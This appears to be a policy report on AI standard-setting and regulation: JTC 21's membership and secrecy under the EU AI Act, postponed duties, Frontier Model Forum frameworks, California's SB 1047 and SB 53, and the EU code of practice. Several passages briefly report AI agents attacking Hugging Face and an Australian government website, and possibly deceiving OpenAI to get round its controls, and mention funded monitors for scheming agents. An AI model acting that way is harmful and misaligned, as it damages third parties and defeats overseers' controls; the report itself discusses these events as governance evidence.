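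Mélanie Gornet's interviews with JTC 21 experts, reported in her doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), suggest a cause other than company influence for the generality of the standards. She reports that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused specialists with technical backgrounds, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. She argues that standards bodies avoid risk by keeping their texts general, so the standards end up recycling the ethics charters that came before the Act. She feared that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthy AI would largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

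Gornet finished the thesis in the first half of 2025, and the drafts may have improved since. The Commission's checklist also warns against standards that merely repeat the law. But if she is right, removing every company employee from the committee would not produce a precise standard on bias, because the remaining members would still have to agree on how much bias is too much. A general text suits many current members, including companies that don't want a numerical limit to meet.

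Gornet and Maxwell doubt that any technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights. Whether a system discriminates unlawfully depends on the circumstances, and they think a judge has to decide. They see standards as useful for encouraging good practice. Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses, which seems sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts job applications may not be tolerable in one that reads X-rays. But this would require many more standards, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish the ones it has.

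### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory built one with 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

| Group | People found | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
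| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person there. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which tended to send several. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are also members of the Frontier Model Forum. All four representatives of Chinese companies came from Huawei.

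The count is useful but rough. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the sample missed at least 57 people. If the true number was 200, the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if everyone missing came from outside business, to 68%, if they all came from business. There is an obvious reason to suspect that consultants are overrepresented, since they, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect bias in who reports membership online.

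A later survey seems to contradict the count. In March 2025, a JTC 21 group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was the majority.

Both figures could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, but self-employed consultants may have described themselves as independent in the other count. Moving all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample out of the company group raises the share outside companies from 45% to 62%. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about whom consultants work for, which neither count can show because participants do not have to declare publicly which clients pay them.

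The makeup of the national committees matters more than these totals, because those committees decide how each country votes. A few of them publish their members. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French and British committees and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society has 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 people on the British one. These figures come from the national bodies' own lists rather than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't count consultants separately on these committees, so the industry shares can't be compared exactly with either the 38% or the 55% for JTC 21.

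### From seats to influence

Experts reach most decisions on a draft by consensus, so a group with most of the seats usually can't simply outvote the others. It helps to have enough people to follow every meeting, propose text and support one another. Gornet found that experts from large companies usually worked in teams. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they lacked the time and money to keep up.

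A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One long-standing participant, speaking anonymously, told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". That may be an extreme case. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder one, in which an expert representing one country defended a comment by a colleague at the same company who represented another.

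Companies that already have an internal policy on, say, data quality can also offer it as a first draft. Later participants have to argue for changes to that text, which is harder than proposing wording where none exists. An official on one national AI committee said that about 20 people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, counting members could overstate or understate a group's influence. Five academics who work hard on the drafts could have more influence than 50 company employees who don't read them, although companies can better afford to pay for the work.

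Leadership positions matter too. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The rules required them to present the position their national committee had agreed, but an unnamed JTC 21 expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. In response to criticism of the Dublin meeting, the Commission said that the national bodies take turns choosing the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence that a company influenced the text, though it is better evidence of how much the company valued the committee.

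Organisations representing small firms, consumers and workers also hold some strong positions. Small Business Standards runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the group on inclusiveness. EU law guarantees these organisations and an environmental coalition a place in the process, though not a vote.

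On average, the EU also gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and the ETUC €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind. The ETUC's grant would pay for a few people, who have to cover machinery and protective equipment as well as AI. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the ETUC, said that just consolidating feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job.

Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts. They had some incentive to say so, since they would otherwise have to explain why they stayed, but the outcome on quality management fits their account. The Commission says that far more experts on consumers, workers and fundamental rights take part in drafting these standards than in its other product safety work, but even if that is true, they may still be outnumbered.

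### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't judge any of this without knowing who proposed which changes, and CEN and CENELEC's rules keep that information from them. Working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, and the code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what or whom they work for. Such rules can help people speak freely and change their minds. They also let a company argue for a weaker requirement without risking its reputation, which it couldn't do in a signed comment to an American agency.

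Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes, and to secure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Commission had told the complainant it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it", although the Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

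In its reply, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor. It said it sends officials to meetings, receives a progress report every six months and reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. It maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content.

The Commission then argued that the public has no overriding interest in seeing the drafts or the minutes. In 2024 the Court had ordered access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the Commission reasoned that a draft isn't yet law. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards. Limiting access to finished standards means the public sees them only after the committee has made its choices. People can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but only on a draft the committee has already finished, and without knowing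 who shaped it.

The Commission also admitted that it doesn't know whom the experts work for. The membership list on the committee's online platform gives only the national body that appointed each person. Without that information, officials probably can't monitor the balance of interests in detail, however many meetings they attend.

The Commission also did not want to apply the rules that govern its own expert groups. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest but a weak reason not to disclose them, since an engineer from Google could still draft a standard if the public knew where she worked. The Commission said only that, before the committee's composition could be published, someone would have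 to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

CEN and CENELEC attached their own short answer. They cited the public enquiry and the formal vote, and said they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Hallensleben had also called the committee's published progress chart highly unusual. People can use these measures to follow the stage of the work but not to find out who is influencing it.

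The inquiry ended in the complainant's favour on at least its central theme. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the standards work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. Her request came five weeks after the citation of EN 18286, so any change will affect only later standards.

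### Late standards and postponed duties

Under the original Act, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices on 2 August 2027. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the first set of duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

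The main official reason for the postponement was the missing standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another lawyers' summary, explains that the delay was meant to give time for harmonised standards and other support measures. That time was needed, because the first citation of a standard, EN 18286, came eleven weeks after the original deadline. Without the amendment, providers would have had to comply without a presumption of conformity for any requirement.

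The law could have applied without the standards, since providers may prove compliance in other ways, but lawmakers chose to wait. They were also under pressure, as the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The missing standards gave that request a practical justification that even supporters of the Act could accept.

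Delay can therefore benefit a company that fails to get the wording it wants. A determined minority can prolong a dispute in a committee that works by consensus, and lawmakers are reluctant to enforce the duty while the standard is missing. The benefit may also outlast the delay, because systems already in service before the new dates come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 could stay outside those duties for years, although under the original timetable it would have had to meet them from launch.

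Some interviewees, whom Corporate Europe Observatory didn't name, suggested that large technology companies might be delaying JTC 21 deliberately because they preferred to write standards at the international level. These interviewees were voicing a suspicion about motive and didn't document what any company had done. The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the only specific delay that the investigation traces to the companies.

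That dispute can't explain why the other standards were late, because it delayed quality management by more than a year and quality management was still the first subject with a cited standard. There are several other possible causes. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final and replaced it two years later. When it reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. No earlier harmonised standards had dealt with fundamental rights, and the participants best qualified to help with that had the least time for the work.

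The delay could also hurt the companies, because without a standard, a firm preparing to sell a high-risk system can't be sure what regulators will accept. Smaller firms suffer most, since they can't pay lawyers to work it out as easily as a company like Microsoft can. This evidence suggests that large companies contributed to the delay of one standard and, along with most other providers, benefited from the postponement. It doesn't show that they caused the postponement by holding up the committee.

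### Standards written by the Commission

The Commission had an alternative to relying on JTC 21. Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt "common specifications", its own technical requirements, which give the same presumption of conformity as the committee's standards would. It can do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards don't adequately address fundamental rights.

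The Commission has good reason to use this power on subjects such as bias. Its officials answer to the European Parliament and the courts. They could consult in public, publish the text free of charge and explain why they chose one limit over another. Companies would still send advice, but under their own names. They would also gain less from prolonging an argument in a committee if the Commission could finish the text without the committee.

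The practical objection is that the Commission would need many more specialists to write requirements on ten subjects, or would have to borrow them, probably from the same companies. The review in February 2025 occupied about a dozen officials, and they only had to comment on drafts others had written. A hurried specification might be worse than a late standard. It could also differ more from requirements used elsewhere, which would raise costs for firms that sell in several markets.

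The Commission's power to adopt common specifications could speed up JTC 21 even if it were never used, because members might work faster if they expected the Commission to take over the work. American nuclear operators similarly took peer review seriously partly because a federal regulator could close their plants. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, a position that put little pressure on members to work faster.

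The amending law may have slightly changed incentives on the committee. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the duty. Under that plan, each month of delay in the committee could have postponed the duties by a month, up to those limits. Lawmakers fixed the dates instead, so a late standard does not automatically postpone the duties.

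Still, they have moved the dates once. The other nine subjects in the Commission's request, including risk management, had no cited standard when EN 18286 appeared in October 2026. If many still lack one in the second half of 2027, the Commission will have to write specifications in a hurry, rely on guidance, let the duties apply without either, or ask for another postponement.

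## How shared safety practices become codes and statutes

JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk systems. For frontier models, by October 2025 a California statute and an EU code both called for safety frameworks, which several developers were already writing. In a safety framework, a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards it will add if a model crosses one.

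Lawmakers may have copied what companies already did, in which case the new rules added little. Or the companies' experience may have made a law possible, which then bound developers that had lagged behind. Comparing the texts, their earlier drafts and their publication dates can partly test these explanations.

### From company frameworks to shared guidance

Individual companies, not the Frontier Model Forum, published the first safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 more developers promised to do the same. The Forum's publications list dates its first brief on the subject, *Components of Safety Frameworks*, to November 2024. Four technical reports followed between April and August 2025, on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors.

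The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that developers decide in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use a biological weapon. Developers then test their models for those capabilities and use the results when deciding on further development and release.

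The report on thresholds, also from the Frontier Model Forum, notes that frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. It describes how the Forum's members choose those risks and decide what level is acceptable. A lawmaker who consults it for best practice therefore learns what six companies do, which may or may not be enough to protect the public.

### What members share and what the fund pays for

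The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Threats include people who try to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

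If a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak that also works on competitors' models, the agreement allows the company to warn the other five before criminals discover it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers. The update contains no figures and no example of a safeguard that a member changed as a result. Security is a fair reason to withhold these details, but without them outsiders have only the Forum's word that the exchange works.

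The Frontier Model Forum has also turned its members' shared knowledge into tools. The newest is a common scale for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened the scale to public comment until 21 December 2026.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum asked for clearer frameworks and legal protections for companies that share information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says voluntary sharing with government may be informal and ongoing, while incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong. The distinction is useful because a regulator needs both early warnings and a dependable record of harm. It also suits the Forum's members, since voluntary sharing lets a developer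 decide what officials learn. NIST hosts material from the Forum that sets out the same distinction, so the idea has at least reached a federal agency.

The AI Safety Fund has paid for tests that regulators might one day use. Besides the virology test, it funded benchmarks on dangerous bacteria, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 second-round projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The grantees include Apollo Research, funded to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and Faculty AI, funded to automate the search for biological risks in models.

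The Meridian Institute originally ran the fund, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Six developers govern the Forum, which now manages grants for research into how to test their products. The tests can still be good, and the recipients include universities and independent laboratories. But the arrangement gives the developers more say over which dangers get a good test, and it is harder to write laws about dangers that don't have one.

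### California's vetoed bill and its successor

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. Both bills were written for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047 would have covered those models only if the computing cost more than $100 million. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

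The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model and the copies they control | None |
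| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Published framework | A safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check | A framework that describes the developer's approach to ten subjects |
| Incident reports | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
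| Updating which models the law covers | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, after advice from a state department |

SB 1047 would have let the state seek penalties from a developer whose model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum for a first offence would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, and more for costlier ones. SB 53 instead penalises a developer for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements about risk, or breaking its own framework. It has no penalty for the harm itself, though injured people may still sue under other laws. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the bill's revenue threshold.

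The rules on incidents also differ more than their names suggest. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as soon as it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much a law's definition of an incident matters. SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested behaviour as an incident if it raised the risk of critical harm, and a swarm of agents breaking into another company might well have qualified. Under SB 53, the attack would have counted only if it killed or injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved agents deceiving OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report it on that last ground, but a lawyer could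 argue either way.

SB 53 goes beyond a duty to publish. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as stepping back from SB 1047's direct mandates and pursuing similar goals through transparency.

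### The reference to industry practice

SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must address, and the first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The California Legislature did not define industry consensus or name a body that decides it. A developer must describe its approach but does not have to follow any such practice. A company could probably satisfy the clause by writing that it had considered the Forum's guidance and rejected it.

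The clause has more force because developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes in its framework that it follows the Forum's guidance on thresholds and then ignores that guidance, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The guidance would then bind that company even though no legislator had voted on it. The company could drop the commitment by changing its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

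This arrangement gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. One developer might promise in its framework not to release a model that fails a particular biology test, while another promises only to take the result into account. If both release a model that fails, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, but the second has probably complied. Publicity may discourage this, since journalists and competitors can compare the two documents, but SB 53 sets no minimum that would stop developers from weakening their wording.

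*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving federal agencies the power to turn best practices from industry commitments into standards that companies must meet. Agencies could then use the Forum's reports when deciding what to require, and a developer could no longer avoid a required practice by leaving it out of its framework.

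### Where the text of SB 53 came from

In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already established the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This supports the view that the law extended an existing practice. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Wiener likewise described the bill as making the large companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable.

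But the finding credits the developers and does not mention the Forum, whose role is harder to establish. Earlier versions of SB 53 referred to "safety and security protocols", while the final one refers to "frontier AI frameworks", a term the Forum had used in the title of its June 2025 report. The required subjects include thresholds, safeguards and outside assessors, which the Forum's technical reports also cover. It seems likely that the drafters knew this work.

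But SB 1047 already included requirements for testing, safeguards, cybersecurity and outside audits in August 2024, when the Forum had published four briefs, none of them on safety frameworks. The bill also required developers to consider "industry best practices" in an annual review. It covered the dangers in the Forum's agreement, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. After vetoing the bill, Newsom set up a working group of academics and policy experts, which also recommended transparency and incident reporting in June 2025. The Forum may therefore have supplied wording for ideas that legislators already had.

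There is better evidence of what industry got removed from legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers.

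The analysis also lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opposing the bill outright, and TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposing it unless amended. It does not match each cut to the organisation that requested it, and Newsom's veto the year before had given Wiener his own reason to be cautious. Still, the analysis is an official account of why provisions were removed, and it suggests that trade associations influenced the cuts. The Forum is not listed among the opponents, and Anthropic, one of its members, supported the bill.

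Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and criticised it for singling out models by size and cost, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a test of company size. His stated objection can't have been the whole reason for the veto. The bills differed mainly in that SB 53 drew on a report from his own experts and asked developers to do much less beyond what they were already doing.

### New York and Illinois

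New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

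The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. The influence of company practice can therefore spread without anyone lobbying for it again. Once California had written the framework into law, a governor who wanted a moderate bill could start from California's text, and companies could argue that different rules would only add to their paperwork.

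Illinois shows that existing practice does not set a fixed limit on what a state can demand. Its SB 315 goes beyond disclosure to require audits, a protection that California's legislators had removed a year after their governor vetoed it. The audits could still disappear if Congress passed something like Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would override state rules on outside evaluation.

### The European code of practice

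The EU AI Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come from those models' advanced capabilities. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the EU's code of practice spells out how to carry out these duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

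A company that signs the code can use it to show how it complies with the Act. This helps less than a harmonised standard, because the code gives no presumption of conformity, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. The Commission has instead promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show it meets them, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

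Experts appointed by the Commission, rather than companies, wrote the code. Euronews (2025) reports that the 13 experts began work in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants. The code is therefore a partial test of whether publicly appointed drafters can keep companies further from the drafting than JTC 21 does.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that participants did not have equal access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 and based on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, found that model developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.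 About 350 other organisations could attend only crowded general meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, one participant recalled, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

Other participants did heavily outnumber model developers, as Google had complained to the Commission, but attending a meeting with hundreds of listeners gives a participant much less influence than talking directly with the person drafting the text. The drafters had a good reason to meet the developers separately, since only the developers could explain whether a proposed test was feasible. The investigation's sources also claimed that the other participants never received the minutes, which is harder to explain.

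The investigation also found that consultants who helped the Commission run the process had business ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a partnership award from Microsoft. The consultants' work included summarising written comments, which could affect what the drafters noticed, but nobody has shown that they distorted any. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

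### What changed between drafts

The best evidence of influence on the code concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to look for. Google and Microsoft each sent governments a paper that asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move it to a list of optional risks. The third draft moved it, so a provider would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

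In this case, two competitors made a precise request, and a later draft included the change they wanted. Their shared wording also shows that they had coordinated or had copied from the same source. The sequence doesn't prove that their request caused the change. The drafters had a legal argument for it, because the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a much weaker model can discriminate just as badly.

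The copyright chapter shows a similar pattern. An earlier draft would have required developers to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. Google and Microsoft had objected that the original measures forced them to prove their innocence.

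Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The Commission had promised that the code would add no extra burden, and the American government sent it a letter criticising the code. Companies could also threaten to stay out, because the code was voluntary. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told the investigators. The drafters needed a code that companies would agree to sign but that was still strict enough to be worth signing.

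The developers did not get everything they wanted. On 10 July 2025, the day the final version of the code came out, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that it still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. A trade association might say that about almost any rule, so the complaint is weak evidence that the code is strict. The code's requirements are better evidence. Providers of the most powerful models must write a safety framework, as they must in California, and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also examine four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Forum's agreement covers close equivalents of the first three. Manipulation was less common in company frameworks, so the European drafters added something by including it.

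### Who signed and who refused

A day after the code of practice on AI models was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft later signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

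Forum membership doesn't explain this pattern well. Meta belongs to the Forum and publishes a safety framework but did not sign the code. xAI is not a member but signed the chapter closest to the Forum's work. The code therefore applies to at least one developer that the Forum's guidance did not bind, which supports the view that public rules can extend a practice beyond the companies that started it.

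Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules, whether or not they signed. At the start of December 2026 it had held those powers for four months, which is little time to investigate a complicated model and decide on a penalty. The code's value to signatories will depend on how closely the Commission examines a company like Meta that has chosen its own method, and signing will look like a mistake if the Commission accepts a weak explanation.

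### How much the rules added

SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports mostly copied existing practice, so they changed very little in the documents of Forum members that already published a framework and test results. Developers can use the "system cards" they already release with new models as their transparency reports. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose.

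SB 53 did more to change what happens when a company breaks a safety promise. Before 2026, a developer could abandon one without telling anyone. Now it has to publish and explain the change, and it risks a penalty if it claims to follow a framework it has quietly dropped. Developers outside the Forum have the same duties once they are large enough. The legislature found that some developers reported too little, which suggests that it wrote the law partly for them, though raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted the smaller ones from these duties.

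Several developers already had frameworks in 2024, however, when SB 1047 passed the legislature and Newsom vetoed it, so company practice did not determine which bill became law. Their practice may have shown him a possible compromise. The law he later signed required companies to keep doing what they said they were already doing, and it left out requirements that would have been new, such as a shutdown capability and annual audits.

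From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers have reported, which will provide the first public figures. If the first summary lists few or no incidents after a year in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face and got into an Australian government website, the most likely explanation will be that legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in 2025.

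## Whether developers keep their shared commitments

California can penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but most promises AI companies have made together carry no penalty. A company keeps them only if it wants to or fears the embarrassment of breaking them.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information about dangers, and guard the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society,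 and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They said they would start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues.

The second set of commitments came from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories from America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The British government's page on the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more had joined by February 2025.

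The Seoul promises were more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and could set them high enough that it would never have to hold back a model.

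Four developers had already agreed at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the institute this access by late April 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

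### Scores on the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal from it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

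The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company describes what its models can do |
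| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is very vague |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
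| Security of model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Weight security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for this commitment in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from the data company Palantir, which gets zero in one count and full marks in the other. A low score may reflect sensible secrecy, since describing a company's defences in detail could help an attacker. Still, at least one company met each of the three requirements in public, so the others could probably disclose more.

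Labelling scored highest even among the eight companies that make audio or image models, averaging 83.9%. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose standard many of them follow. The other two, Stability AI and Apple, scored 75% and zero. The coalition probably helped companies keep this promise by giving them a specification to build to. The promise is also fairly easy to keep, since it doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

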